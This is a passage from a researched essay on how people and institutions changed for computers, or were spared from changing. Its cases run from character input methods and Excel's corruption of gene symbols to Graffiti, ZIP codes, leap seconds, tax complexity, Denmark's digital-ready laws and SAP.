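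The other loss is handwriting. People who type English still spell out each word, so they can always write it by hand, but typing pinyin gives no practice in the strokes of a character. English writers call the result character amnesia, and the Chinese expression for it means "lift the pen, forget the character". Unger noted in 1988 that users of Japanese word processors were forgetting kanji. The linguist Kabashima Tadao told him in 1985 that he had noticed the same thing but was not worried, because in future people would need only to recognize characters and know their readings.

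A Japanese government survey in early 2012 got valid answers from 2,069 people aged 16 or older. Of these, 66.5 percent thought that they were losing the ability to write kanji correctly by hand because they used computers and phones for email, up from 41.3 percent ten years earlier. The share was highest among people in their forties, at 79.5 percent. Among both teenagers and people over 60, it had risen from under 30 percent to around 50 percent. The proportion who found writing by hand a bother had also risen, by 10.1 points to 42 percent. Language Log's *Japanese survey on forgetting how to write kanji* reproduces these figures from a newspaper report.

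These are people's opinions of their own ability, not the results of a dictation test. Some may overestimate how well they used to write kanji. In a national test in 1948, long before word processors, people did worst at writing kanji from dictation, and the examiners judged only 6.2 percent of people fully literate. Still, the rise over ten years is large and hard to explain without the change in how people wrote.

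A more recent survey, reported by China Daily in 2018, asked a different question. It found that just over 72 percent of Japanese people considered characters an indispensable part of their language, while about 52 percent attached great importance to writing them. The evidence from China is thinner. In Language Log's *Character Amnesia*, Mair describes asking nearly 200 people literate in Chinese how they typed. About 98 percent used pinyin, but half of them were professional teachers of Chinese, and he asked about typing rather than forgetting characters. In response to worries about forgetting, Chinese broadcasters have held televised dictation contests, and the education ministry has increased handwriting in schools.

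Whether people will also forget how to *read* characters is disputed. The linguist William Hannas argued that recognition fades once writing skills do. Mass literacy has not visibly suffered, but a slower loss is still possible, and none of these surveys measured reading.

### Mullaney against Unger

Mullaney and Unger draw very different conclusions from this history. In his 2024 book *The Chinese Computer*, Mullaney calls typing with an input method "hypography," in which the keys a person presses are instructions for retrieving the text, not the text itself. He argues that hypography is now the global norm and that it can be faster than ordinary typing. In his account, China and the rest of the non-Western world "saved the Western-designed computer" by overcoming its limits, rather than the West rescuing Chinese writing by inventing the computer. He is right that the machines had to change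 a good deal. None of the personal computers exported to China in the 1980s worked with Chinese as sold, and even the printers needed modification.

Unger's review of the book accuses Mullaney of considering only the machine and saying little about how long people take to learn the code. Unger also objects that Mullaney's list of innovations lumps together different things. The software that joins Arabic letters, for instance, is for displaying text and has hardly anything to do with typing it. Unger sees no evidence that Chinese was needed for prediction or autocompletion to appear.

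Their sharpest disagreement is about speed. Mullaney's main example is Huang Zhenyu, who used Wubi in a Chinese typing contest in 2013. Huang copied his first 31 characters in about five seconds, a rate of 372 a minute, and averaged 221.9 over 20 minutes. Mullaney compares the opening burst to about 375 English words a minute. But Chinese words average more than one character, and at Unger's figure of 1.7 characters per word, 372 characters make 219 words. The 20-minute average works out at about 130 words a minute, which is fast but within the reach of expert English typists. A commenter under Moser's review of the book, also titled *The Chinese Computer*, maintains that someone else won the contest and that Mullaney's account is largely fictional, and thinks that lifelong Wubi users can manage perhaps 200 characters a minute.

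All these speeds are for copying, and Unger points out that most people type to compose. Moser, who admires much of the book, adds that most users would rather have a method that is easy to learn than one that breaks records. He also tried Mullaney's challenge to English typists to call up a Shakespeare sonnet by typing the initials of its words. The initials didn't work, but Google's search box offered the opening line after seven keystrokes.

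Unger still thinks many computer tasks need no characters. His example is Japan's pension system, where clerks moved paper records onto computers without keeping the pronunciations of people's names. The same kanji can have several readings, so thousands of people who had paid their contributions had trouble proving who they were.

Contrary to Unger's position, an efficient general-purpose input system turned out to be possible, if efficiency includes the time it takes to learn. Prediction made pinyin and kana input good enough for hundreds of millions of users, and speech recognition now lets them skip the keyboard. His warnings about what users would lose were more accurate. In 1988 he wrote that unless the Japanese typed kanji only where they needed kanji on the page, they would "unwittingly lose the very kanji culture they seek to preserve". This overstates the loss, since people still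 read kanji everywhere, but it fairly describes what has happened to handwriting.

### Model English and controlled languages

Stuart Dodd, a sociologist at the University of Washington, proposed in June 1952 that people write texts for machine translation in "Model English", a regularized form of the language. He was speaking at the first conference on machine translation, held at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each word would have only one meaning, and grammar and word order would follow uniform patterns. Computers of the time had no good way to choose between two senses of a word, so Dodd wanted writers to remove the ambiguity before the text reached the machine.

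The public never wrote Model English, but some companies adopted similar ideas for their manuals, in systems known as controlled languages. From the late 1970s Xerox wrote manuals in a restricted English to suit its translation software. The machinery maker Caterpillar began in the 1970s with a vocabulary of under a thousand words, meant to let mechanics abroad read its manuals without translation. In the 1990s it replaced this with a much larger controlled English, designed to work with a translation system from Carnegie Mellon University. The aerospace industry's Simplified Technical English limits instructions to 20 words a sentence and gives most approved words one meaning. For example, "follow" means "come after", so manuals tell mechanics to "obey" safety instructions, not "follow" them.

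Only these companies adopted the rules, which is consistent with the cost formula. A company has few technical writers to train, and it can translate one manual that follows the rules into a dozen languages.

Better machines have since weakened the case for the rules. In *Evaluation of the Impact of Controlled Language on Neural Machine Translation Compared to Other MT Architectures*, Marzouk and Hansen-Schirra (2019) rewrote German technical sentences to follow nine common rules, then ran both versions through five translation systems. The rules helped the older kinds of system. The neural system, which had learned to translate from large numbers of examples, did best on the untouched sentences and gained nothing overall from the rewriting. The study covers one language pair, one type of text and nine rules, so companies with other needs might still benefit. But neural translation has improved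 a great deal since 2019, and the rules are unlikely to have become more useful to it.

Simplified Technical English is still in use because its main purpose was always to help human readers with limited English. Short sentences help an aircraft mechanic however well software can translate long ones.

### Kazakhstan's apostrophes

Kazakhstan tried to fit its national alphabet to a keyboard. Under Soviet rule Kazakh had moved from Arabic script to Latin letters in 1929 and to Cyrillic in 1940. In April 2017 President Nursultan Nazarbayev called for a return to Latin letters by 2025. Kazakh has several sounds that the 26 basic Latin letters don't cover. Other languages add marks for such sounds, like the dots in Turkish *ö*, but Nazarbayev wanted no hooks or extra dots, so that people could type Kazakh on any standard keyboard. The alphabet he decreed that October used apostrophes instead,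 so "Republic of Kazakhstan" became *Qazaqstan Respy'bli'kasy*.

Linguists and much of the public objected that the result was ugly and hard to read. The apostrophes also caused problems in the software they were meant to suit, because hashtags and many search tools treat an apostrophe as the end of a word. In February 2018 Nazarbayev replaced them with accents and letter pairs such as *sh*. In 2021 the government presented another version, with dots and hooks much like those in Turkish.

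The keyboard problem already had a simple solution. Kazakh Cyrillic has nine letters that Russian lacks, and people had long typed them on standard keyboards using a software layout that puts most of them on the number row. The same method works for *ö*. Nazarbayev was asking millions of people to write awkwardly because of a limitation that a small file could remove.

### Scoring the cases

The four questions from the opening section give the following results.

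| Case | Written forecast? | Who changed? | Who paid? | Did people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese characters | Yes, in 1980, but with no deadline | Engineers changed the machines, and typists learned to type by sound | Developers, people who had to learn Mandarin, and everyone whose handwriting declined | Characters never went, and most typists dropped shape-based codes for pinyin |
| Japanese kanji | Partly: Unger mainly gave advice, in 1984 and 1987 | Makers of word processors, and users who type by sound | Buyers of the machines, and users who forgot how to write kanji | The public never took up roman letters for stored text |
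| Model English | No, a proposal of 1952 | Technical writers at some companies | Mostly their employers | Neural translation removed much of the need, but rules for human readers remain |
| Kazakh apostrophes | A 2017 decree with a 2025 target | Almost nobody | The government, and publishers who had begun to prepare | Yes, within four months |

Only the 1980 prediction comes close to forecasting that writing would be simplified, and it was wrong. Unger gave advice, Dodd made a proposal and Nazarbayev issued a decree, so their failures are better evidence of what people will accept than of how well anyone foresaw it. The table gives Japan and China separate rows, but the cases overlap because both solved the same problem with the same kind of program.

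Turkey dropped Arabic letters in 1928, and Vietnam switched to the Latin alphabet within roughly a generation. In *Codes of Modernity* (2023), the historian Uluğ Kuzuoğlu attributes the script reforms of that period to the telegraph and other new ways of handling information, which made older scripts look inefficient and created a demand for mass literacy. If he is right, machines helped push whole peoples to change how they wrote. Unger doubts the timing and gives a political reason for Vietnam's change: Ho Chi Minh embraced the Latin spelling because he needed to educate people quickly and mobilize them against the French. Most Vietnamese could not yet read, so they had no old habit to give up, unlike the educated Chinese whom Zhou Enlai needed.

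## Case histories of people who changed for machines

The campaigns to simplify writing mostly failed, but people do sometimes change for machines. Geneticists renamed genes, owners of handheld computers learned a new alphabet, Americans added five digits to their addresses, and the world's timekeepers agreed to let clocks drift away from the sun. These four cases were chosen because people changed, so they can't show how often that happens. They are more useful for examining what happened to each change once better machines made it unnecessary.

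### Gene symbols and Excel

Geneticists refer to each human gene by a short symbol, such as *SEPT1* for septin 1. Microsoft Excel converts a month followed by a number into a date. A researcher who opens a list of genes in Excel may find 1-Sep instead of *SEPT1*, or may not notice the change among thousands of rows. Excel stores the date as a count of days since 1900 and discards the original text, so turning the cell back into text produces a five-digit number.

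When their gene-analysis programs kept rejecting some gene names as unknown, Zeeberg, Riss and colleagues (2004) traced the problem to Excel, which was converting the names to dates. *Mistaken Identifiers* lists 30 vulnerable gene names and reports the same error in a carefully curated public database. The researchers hoped Microsoft would stop making the conversion the default.

Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, measured how often the errors appeared in published papers. They collected 35,175 Excel files published with papers in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015. Their script treated a column as a gene list if the first 20 rows held at least five gene symbols, then searched the whole column for dates and for numbers in scientific notation. They opened every flagged file to confirm the errors. Of 3,597 papers with a gene list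 in Excel, 704, or 19.6 percent, contained an error. One wrong name was enough to count a paper, so the figure does not mean that a fifth of the data was wrong. But in 166 of the 987 affected files, nothing else in the file identified the lost gene.

Five years later Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, found that the publicity had not helped. There were errors in 3,436 of 11,117 papers with Excel gene lists, or 30.9 percent, and the yearly rate stayed between 28 and 33 percent from 2014 to 2020. The rise from 19.6 percent does not show that researchers had become more careless, because the two teams counted differently. The second team searched open-access genomics papers from thousands of journals, and it also counted the five-digit numbers, which made up about 16 percent of the damaged files it classified. Without those, the rate would still be roughly 26 percent,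 so the wider choice of journals probably explains much of the difference.

The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC), which approves human gene symbols, first tried to teach people to change their Excel settings. In *New collaboration with TGMI* (2017), the committee conceded that it could not reach every biologist and clinician who used Excel. A project to bring genetics into medical practice had also warned it that mistakes in clinics were inevitable.

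Teaching was also a weak remedy because, as The Verge pointed out, one scientist may format a file correctly and the next may open it without the formatting and bring the dates back. Suppose nine researchers in ten handle Excel properly. If five of them open and save a file in turn, the chance that all five handle it properly and the file stays intact is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or 59 percent. A new symbol is safe whoever opens the file.

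Microsoft had little reason to act. Elspeth Bruford, the committee's coordinator, told The Verge that gene lists were "quite a limited use case" and that a vast number of other people relied on the feature. The geneticists had few people to retrain and one body that could decide for them all. Still, the first consultation with researchers who published on these genes had mixed results, and the committee changed the symbols during 2019 only after several more rounds, according to HGNC's *Summer newsletter 2020* (2020). SEPT became SEPTIN, MARCH became MARCHF, MARC became MTARC and *DEC1* became *DELEC1*. In August 2020 The Verge reported that some 27 genes had new symbols. Geneticists had accommodated software before, such as by renaming *CARS* to *CARS1* so that literature searches would not return articles about cars, but Bruford said this was the first time the committee had rewritten its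 guidelines because of a software problem.

Microsoft then changed Excel, but its first setting for turning off automatic conversions, in 2022, did not cover conversions to dates. *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac* (Fifadra, 2023) announced one that did, 19 years after the first published complaint. Excel still converts data to dates unless the user unticks a box in the settings, and the setting doesn't apply while a macro, a small program inside a spreadsheet, is running. Several users commented under the announcement that Excel was still converting their data, though some were complaining about long phone numbers rather than dates.

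Other software changed too, not always for the better. In 2016 Google Sheets left gene symbols unchanged and the free program LibreOffice converted them. By 2021 Google Sheets converted them and LibreOffice did not.

Geneticists have kept the new names. *An Endothelial Address for the Sphingosine 1-Phosphate Axis* (2026) used the committee's table of August 2026, in which MARCHF and SEPTIN were still the current symbols, and had to translate older data to match. But the renaming solved only part of the problem. Abeysooriya and colleagues found 1,544 vulnerable gene names in 104 kinds of organism. They also found papers in which Excel had apparently turned *AGO2* into 2 August, probably because someone was using it in Italian, Spanish or Portuguese, and *TAMM41* into January 1941, from the Finnish *tammikuu*. Files that Excel damaged before the renaming are still in circulation. Bora, McKenzie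 and Ziemann (2026), in *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis*, call such symbols "unfortunately common" in a major public archive. They recommend that programs rely on permanent numerical identifiers, which would let people choose gene names freely.

### Graffiti and the Newton

Apple's Newton MessagePad, a handheld computer launched in 1993, was supposed to read its owner's ordinary handwriting. It did this so badly that the comic strip *Doonesbury* made fun of it. In the strip, as O'Reilly's *Typing Without a Keyboard* retells it, a man writes "Does this work?" and the Newton transcribes "Egg freckles?" An Apple employee told *Time* (2012) that he began to worry when he saw the marketing manager adding words to the dictionary by hand an hour before the launch demonstration.

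Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm, had written handwriting recognition software and noticed that it worked best on his own writing. In *From the Desk to the Palm*, he recalls asking, "What if we just told people to write a particular way?" The result was Graffiti, a simplified alphabet that Palm used on its PalmPilot in 1996. Hawkins thought people could tolerate a recognizer's mistakes if they could tell what they had done wrong. With ordinary handwriting recognition they could not tell, because the same scrawl might work on one attempt and fail on the next.

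Graffiti also removed the hardest part of the computation. To read normal printing, a program has to work out where one letter ends and the next begins. A vertical stroke might be a finished "l" or the first half of a "t". In Graffiti each letter is a single stroke, so it ends when the pen lifts. Users could write all the letters on top of one another in the same small box. The recognizer needed about 44 kilobytes of permanent storage and 8 kilobytes of working memory.

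MacKenzie and Zhang (1997), in *The Immediate Usability of Graffiti*, measured how easily people could learn the Graffiti alphabet. Twenty-one of its 26 strokes matched an ordinary capital or small letter, or 79 percent when each letter was weighted by its frequency in English. After studying a chart of the strokes for one minute, 25 students and staff at the University of Guelph who had never used a pen computer wrote the alphabet five times from memory. The computer read 86 percent of their letters correctly, again weighted by frequency. After five minutes of practice the figure was 97 percent, and it was the same a week later with no practice in between.

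So learning Graffiti took about six minutes, which happens to match the time for the imaginary insurance customers in the earlier example. Some letters were harder than the average suggests. Only 36 percent of first attempts at V succeeded, because the computer read a carelessly drawn V as a U, and after a week accuracy on both V and X had slipped back to about 80 percent. The volunteers wrote the alphabet in order, without time pressure, and the experiment did not measure how fast they could write a message. It shows that Graffiti was easy to learn, but not whether it was pleasant to use every day.

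Machines soon got better at reading ordinary handwriting. Apple's researchers built a second recognizer for the Newton, and its technical lead writes in *Apple-Newton Handwriting Recognition* that many people called it the first genuinely usable one. Apple discontinued the Newton in 1998 but later put the recognizer's core into its desktop operating system.

Graffiti lasted until 2003, when PalmSource, Palm's software arm, replaced it with a version of a rival system called Jot, whose letters were closer to normal printing. A lawsuit makes the reason less clear. Xerox had patented an earlier single-stroke alphabet, and in December 2001 a judge ruled that Graffiti infringed the patent, according to eWeek's *Graffiti Gets Jolt From Jot*. BetaNews' *PalmSource Drops Graffiti for Jot* (2003) reports that PalmSource admitted the case had played a part. PalmSource's marketing director, quoted in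 Neowin's *Writing on the Wall for Graffiti*, gave a different reason: "People don't want to learn a new alphabet." A court eventually held the Xerox patent invalid, Pinsent Masons reported, but Palm had already switched.

The lawsuit can't explain why Hawkins himself turned to keyboards. In 2001 his next company, Handspring, offered its Treo phone with either a thumb keyboard or a Graffiti pad at the same price, and staff expected the keyboard version to sell better, according to The Register (2001). Handspring's slides (2002) listed "slower data input" as Graffiti's drawback and speed as the keyboard's advantage. The company aimed a later model at people who "never wanted to learn Graffiti", in words quoted in InternetNews' *Handspring Airs 2 New Treos*. Költringer and Grechenig's *Comparing the Immediate Usability of Graffiti 2 and Virtual Keyboard* found that even with the revised alphabet,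 beginners were significantly slower than with an on-screen keyboard.

After 2007, touchscreen phones replaced both the Newton's approach and Palm's with the QWERTY layout. Most buyers already knew QWERTY, so, like Chinese typists using pinyin, they had almost nothing to learn.

### ZIP codes and machines that read addresses

The US Post Office Department introduced the ZIP code on 1 July 1963. The first digit stands for a region of the country, the next two for a sorting centre and the last two for a post office or delivery zone. Before ZIP codes, clerks had to memorize which towns went with which route. The code let less experienced clerks sort the mail and gave machines a short number to process.

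The Post Office Department could not practically force private letter writers to use ZIP codes, so it ran an advertising campaign with a cartoon postman called Mr. ZIP. But from 1967 it required companies that sent mail in bulk to sort it by ZIP code. It also introduced the two-letter state abbreviations in 1963, because many companies' addressing machines had room for only 23 characters on the line that now had to hold the city, state and code.

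In 1965 the Post Office Department began using a reader in Detroit that recognized the ZIP code on typed envelopes. Machines took three more decades to read handwriting. Clerks handled the letters the machines could not read, and from the 1990s they could do this far from the mail. A camera sent a picture of the envelope to an encoding centre, where an operator typed enough of the address for a computer to finish it. The Postal Service had 55 of these centres at the peak in the late 1990s. By the end of 2013 only one was left, in Salt Lake City, because the software had improved. Around that time, the Postal Service said its computers could read about 98 percent of handwritten addresses.

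The software, much of it from the University at Buffalo, first looked for the ZIP code and the house number, since digits are easier to recognize than cursive words. It then looked up which streets in that ZIP code had a house with that number. The list was usually short, and the program only had to choose the name that best matched the handwriting. Without a ZIP code, it would have had to consider every street in the city named on the envelope. People had added the five digits to suit earlier, less flexible machines, and those digits made the later machines easier to build.

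In 1983 the Postal Service asked people to add four digits to the five-digit ZIP code, which narrowed the address to a block or building. Companies used the extra digits in return for lower postage. Most households never learned theirs and didn't have to, because a computer that could read the street address could look up the full code and print it on the envelope as a barcode.

### Leap seconds

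Atomic clocks are steadier than the Earth's rotation, which varies slightly and has tended to lag behind them. Since 1972, timekeepers have kept Coordinated Universal Time, the basis of civil time everywhere, within 0.9 seconds of the Earth's rotation by occasionally adding a leap second. They have added 27, the most recent at the end of 2016.

When timekeepers add a leap second, the official clock reads 23:59:60 before midnight. Many computers can't represent that time because they count exactly 86,400 seconds in every day. They repeat a second instead, and a program may then record an event as ending before it began. A leap second in June 2012 brought down Reddit and disrupted the reservation system that Qantas used. The one at the end of 2016 broke part of the internet company Cloudflare's address service, because its code didn't allow for time running backwards. Timekeepers announce leap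 seconds only about six months ahead, so programmers can't build in a list of future ones.

Engineers did try adapting computers to leap seconds. Google slows its clocks slightly for many hours around a leap second, a method it calls smearing, so that its computers never have to handle the extra one. Other companies smeared over different periods, so during those hours their clocks differed from each other and from official time.

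In November 2022 the General Conference on Weights and Measures, the treaty body in charge of units of measurement, resolved to raise the permitted gap of 0.9 seconds by 2035. It cited the risk to satellite navigation, telecommunications and power networks, and wanted a limit that would keep the clock free of jumps for at least a century. It asked for a proposed limit in time for its next meeting, due in 2026. Governments in the International Telecommunication Union backed the plan in 2023 but allowed for a delay until 2040 where operators can't replace old equipment sooner.

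Ending leap seconds will affect the public very little. From 1972 to 2016 timekeepers added about 0.6 leap seconds a year, and at that pace clocks would take a century to drift a minute from the Earth's rotation. A sundial already differs from a clock by up to a quarter of an hour at some times of year, even before allowing for time zones. Astronomers and satellite operators will have more to do, because some of their software treats official time as a close measure of the Earth's rotation and will need a separate correction.

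### Which changes lasted

Of the three changes already in effect, people dropped only the Graffiti alphabet, which was the easiest to drop. Anyone who bought a phone with a keyboard could stop using Graffiti immediately without asking anyone, and no other system depended on it.

Geneticists could in principle restore *SEPT1*, since Excel now has a setting that stops it from converting gene symbols to dates. But they would have to rename the genes a second time and sort out which papers used which version, all for a symbol that worked no better than *SEPTIN1*. Keeping the new symbol takes no effort. Writing a ZIP code does take a few seconds an envelope, but much else has come to depend on the codes. Address-reading software starts from them, and insurers use them to set prices. Like the old gene symbols, leap seconds will probably not return once they are dropped. Better software could handle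 them, but after a few decades without any, few programmers would want them back.

A central body made each of the lasting changes, whereas Palm could only set the rules for its own devices. Central authority was not enough to save Kazakhstan's apostrophes, which would have changed the look of everything Kazakhs read. The Post Office, by contrast, left the street address alone and asked for a number after it. The public accepted the five-digit ZIP code in the 1960s but mostly ignored the four extra digits introduced in 1983, by which time a computer could supply them.

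## The legal and administrative record on complex rules

Americans added five digits to their addresses so that machines could sort the mail. Government forms ask for much more, and every form is based on a body of rules. Computers could have changed those rules in two opposite ways. Lawmakers might have simplified them so that a program could apply them, or stopped trying to keep them simple because a program can follow a rule however complicated it is. Statutes are dated and kept on record, so historians can check which happened, though finding out why is harder.

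### Weizenbaum's claim

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought computers had spared institutions from having to change. He was arguing against essays that, as Weizenbaum (1972) described them in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, typically began with the good that computers had done and often went on to argue that the social order would have collapsed without them. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he agreed that computers had arrived just in time, but he thought they had saved social and political arrangements that people might otherwise have had to rebuild.

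Weizenbaum gave his clearest example to Diana ben-Aaron (1985) in *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*, an interview for MIT's student newspaper. Around 1960, American banks bought computers to cope with a growing population that wrote more and more checks. Without computers, he said, the banks might have had to decentralize or split into regions, a "social invention" instead of a technical one. He therefore called the computer "a fundamentally conservative force". Weizenbaum had been on the General Electric team that developed ERMA, the Bank of America's deposit accounting system, according to Computers and People (1976), a magazine that reprinted part of his book. He was enjoying himself too much to think about social side effects, and he told ben-Aaron that one of the hard problems was building a machine that could handle checks of different sizes, some of them crumpled from customers'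 pockets.

Nobody can observe what the banks would have done without computers, and Weizenbaum said only that they "might" have decentralized. ERMA also changed banking somewhat. It read account numbers printed in magnetic ink along the bottom of each check, so banks gave numbers to customers whom clerks had once filed by name. A better test of his claim needs public rules, a known period in which computers took over the work, and some measure of complexity before and after. The American income tax nearly meets all three requirements.

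### American income tax after the pencil

The law professor Lawrence Zelenak argued in *Complex Tax Legislation in the TurboTax Era* (2010) that Congress could not impose long calculations on millions of taxpayers when returns were prepared by hand. People who did their own returns would have complained, and those who hired help would have objected to the fee. Even tax preparation firms might have struggled to find enough staff who could do the calculations. Software removed that limit within about fifteen years. Taxpayers and their preparers used computers for 13 percent of individual returns in 1987, 67 percent for 1997 and 89 percent for 2006.

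Zelenak blamed two features of the law. One is the alternative minimum tax, which requires people to calculate what they owe under the ordinary rules and again under rules that disallow many deductions, then pay the higher amount. Congress created the original version in 1969 to catch wealthy people who avoided tax, and it applied to only 20,000 taxpayers in 1970. By 2001 it applied to 1.3 million, and by 2005 to 4 million. Congress had cut the ordinary tax but not the alternative one, so the alternative came out higher for many people who simply lived in high-tax states or had children. Zelenak thought their complaints would have been a serious obstacle to the tax's growth if they had been doing the calculations by hand.

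The other feature was the phase-out, a rule that shrinks a tax benefit as income rises. The 1975 credit for low-paid workers was worth $400 to an eligible parent who earned $4,000. It fell by ten cents for each extra dollar and reached zero at $8,000. One such rule is easy enough to follow, but in 1997 alone Congress created a child credit, two education credits, a deduction for student loan interest and two kinds of savings account, and attached a phase-out to each. By 2006 phase-outs affected more than 70 million of the 138 million individual returns.

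Software does these sums correctly, but usually after the year is over, when it is too late to act on them. Zelenak imagined a couple who know their tax rate is 25 percent and so expect to keep $750 of an extra $1,000. If their income falls in the range where the child credit shrinks, they lose another $50 and keep $700. They can't easily see why, because the program shows them only the total. He thought this harmed democracy as well as planning, writing that "Taxation without comprehension is as inimical to democracy as taxation without representation."

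Tax software is an intermediary that asks people ordinary questions and turns their answers into forms, much as an input method turns pinyin into characters. Input methods left Chinese writing unchanged, but Congress could keep adding to the tax rules that the software handles. In the cost formula, software reduced c, the burden on each taxpayer, but only in part, since people still have to keep records and type in the figures. Lawmakers offset some of that reduction by adding rules.

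Better machines can also improve a rule. The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), used to let people calculate interest with an inaccurate shortcut called the Rule of 78s. In 1982 Hewlett-Packard began selling a portable financial calculator, and the next year the IRS withdrew the shortcut, apart from a narrow exception. Zelenak looked for good tax laws that software had made possible in the same way and found no compelling example.

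#### Did software cause the complexity?

Zelenak admitted that he could not prove his claim. Some phase-outs are older than tax software, and when Congress passed the important 1986 ones, only about one return in eight was prepared by computer. He relied on the timing and on the idea that the removal of a limit was the simplest explanation for what followed.

The length of the official instructions gives a rough check. Brady's *The Hidden Cost of the Tax Code* (2026) counted the pages of instructions for Form 1040, the main individual return, from 1935 onwards. Brady wrote the report for the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, which campaigns for simpler taxes. On recent computer use, the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *National Taxpayer Advocate's Introductory Remarks* (2025) put the share of individual returns filed electronically at over 95 percent.

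| Tax year | Pages of instructions | Change over ten years | Returns done on computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 17 | +6% | None |
| 1975 | 39 | +129% | None |
| 1985 | 52 | +33% | 13% in 1987 |
| 1995 | 84 | +62% | 67% for 1997 |
| 2005 | 142 | +69% | 89% for 2006 |
| 2015 | 236 | +66% | No figure |
| 2025 | 262 | +11% | Over 95% filed electronically in the 2025 season |

This supports Zelenak only in part. The instructions did grow faster after 1985, as software spread. But they had already more than doubled between 1965 and 1975, when everyone still worked by hand, and they have grown slowly since 2015, although the limit he described was long gone by then.

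Other measures are worse. The form shrank from 79 lines to 23 in 2018, largely because the IRS moved lines to separate schedules. Brady also adds up official estimates of the time people spend on federal taxes. The total fell from 7.85 billion hours in 2019 to 6.08 billion in 2020, when the IRS corrected its overestimate for businesses. The largest item in the 2025 figures is the form on which brokers report their customers' sales, at 2.18 billion hours, more than for all individual income tax returns. The IRS expects 4.36 billion of these forms, so its estimate is half an hour each. Brokers' computers presumably produce most of them in bulk, so people are unlikely to spend nearly that long on each.

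Some tax rules allow a deduction only for spending above a certain share of income, such as medical bills over 7.5 percent of it. Software handles these floors as easily as phase-outs, yet Congress multiplied only the phase-outs. Zelenak's explanation is that phase-outs, unlike floors, let Congress raise taxes on better-off people without openly raising rates and reserve new benefits for lower-income families. So the motive was political, and software at most removed an obstacle.

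A Tax Policy Center commentator whose 2011 return ran to 59 pages blamed programs like TurboTax for making it easier to write incomprehensible law. The economist Donald Marron (2012), in *Should We Blame TurboTax for Tax Code Complexity?*, agreed and compared the effect to that of low-fat cookies, which lead people to eat more cookies. Marron also relayed a more serious charge, based on lobbying records, against Intuit, the company that makes TurboTax. Because Intuit makes its money by translating the tax code, it has little reason to want a code that people can read for themselves.

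Congress later simplified some of this. A 2017 law nearly doubled the standard deduction, the flat amount people can subtract from their income instead of listing expenses. Brady estimates that this made filing simpler for about 30 million Americans, and Congress kept the change in 2025. The 2017 law also raised the exemption from the alternative minimum tax. According to the Tax Policy Center's *How did the TCJA change the AMT?*, the number of people paying that tax was projected to fall from more than 5 million in 2017 to 200,000 in 2018. Software was nearly universal by then, so it had not made complexity permanent. It also hadn't stopped lawmakers from adding more, and the tax code has grown from 3.96 million words after the 2017 law to about 4.26 million.

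This evidence supports Weizenbaum's claim that computers can relieve an institution of pressure to simplify. If he also meant that the institution then stays as it was, the evidence supports him less, because the tax system kept changing, mostly towards more rules.

### Denmark's digital-ready laws

By contrast, Danish politicians changed how they write laws so that computers could apply them. Part of the background was the state's failed attempt to collect all public debts through one central system. In *Leveraging the process of legislative drafting as a stepping stone*, a 2024 talk on the Danish reforms, Olsen blamed the failure on incomplete data and a tangle of laws. Each type of debt had its own interest rates, fees, time limits, rights of appeal and rules on when the state could take money from wages.

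In January 2018 all the parties in parliament agreed that new legislation should be "digital-ready" from 1 July that year. The Agency for Digital Government's *Agreement on digital-ready legislation* gives their reasons: vague concepts and many exceptions confused citizens, slowed down cases and made public IT projects late and expensive. It lists seven principles:

1. Rules should be simple and clear.
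2. Authorities should be able to communicate with the public digitally.
3. A computer should be able to process cases, wholly or partly.
4. Authorities should share concepts and reuse one another's data.
5. They should handle data securely.
6. They should use the IT systems that the state already has.
7. The rules should let computers check for fraud and mistakes.

The third principle requires the most of lawmakers, because it favours "objective criteria", conditions that a program can check in a register. In 2020, for example, parliament voted to pay 1,000 kroner to people who had received a pension, student grant or other listed benefit in April that year. A computer could draw up the list, and most of the roughly 2.2 million recipients got the money without applying. Anyone the registers had missed could still apply. If the law had given the money to people "in particular need", an official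 would have had to judge each case. The agreement reserves that kind of judgment for matters such as child welfare.

Denmark adapted its law on environmental zones to camera enforcement. Several Danish cities restrict older diesel trucks, buses and vans in these zones. Police used to check windshield stickers more or less at random. Now cameras read the number plates, and a computer looks up each vehicle's age and particle filter in the national register. Because a camera can identify a vehicle but not its driver, the law now makes the owner liable for the fine unless the driver accepts responsibility. Drivers no longer need a sticker, which the industry had wanted to drop, but owners took on a new legal risk.

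The debt law was more drastic. Millions of old debts had records too unreliable for the new collection system. Rather than write the money off or review the records by hand, Parliament allowed the tax ministry to apply standard assumptions where the data left reasonable doubt, and it postponed the date on which those debts would expire. People who owed the state money therefore bore some of the consequences of its poor records.

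The Agency for Digital Government's *Evaluation of the effort to make legislation digital-ready* (2021) compared the bills that ministries sent to its review unit in the first two parliamentary years. The share that complied with the principle on automatic processing rose from 9 to 31 percent. The unit judged that principle relevant to about half the bills, so compliance among those rose from roughly one in five to three in five. Compliance with the principle on simple and clear rules rose much less, from 24 to 31 percent of all bills reviewed. Older laws hardly changed, and 63 percent of the senior officials interviewed said their ministry had not systematically reviewed them.

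These results need caution because the agency was judging its own programme and had no figures from before 2018. The interview percentages (13, 25, 63) also look as if they come from only eight people. Still, the Danish record is better evidence of cause than the American one, because the Danish politicians put their reason in writing. Congress never said it was adding phase-outs because software could handle them. But Danish officials told the evaluators that the seven principles closely resembled the ordinary ideals of good legal drafting, so ministries might have written some of the clearer laws anyway.

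### Companies that bought standard software

Companies face the same choice when they buy business software. SAP, a German company founded in 1972, sells programs that run a firm's accounts, stock, purchasing and payroll from one shared set of data. The programs come with a standard way of doing each job, such as turning an order into an invoice. A firm can pay programmers to alter the software, but it then has to test the changes, and sometimes redo them, whenever SAP releases a new version. Consultants therefore often advise the firm to change its procedures instead, an approach they call "fit to standard".

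The supermarket chain Lidl valued its stock at the price it had paid, while SAP's standard program for retailers used the retail price. According to German press reports, Lidl had the software altered to keep its own method. In 2018 it abandoned the project after about seven years and a reported 500 million euros.

An alteration like Lidl's makes F in the cost formula a recurring expense that the firm has to bear alone, while SAP spreads the cost of its standard procedure over thousands of customers. The people who would have to change are also employees, and the formula predicts that employees will do most of the changing. Most firms probably change both the software and their own practices, as Leonard-Barton found. It is hard to be more exact because newspapers report expensive failures but not firms that quietly change how they value their stock.

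### Rebuilding offices with AI

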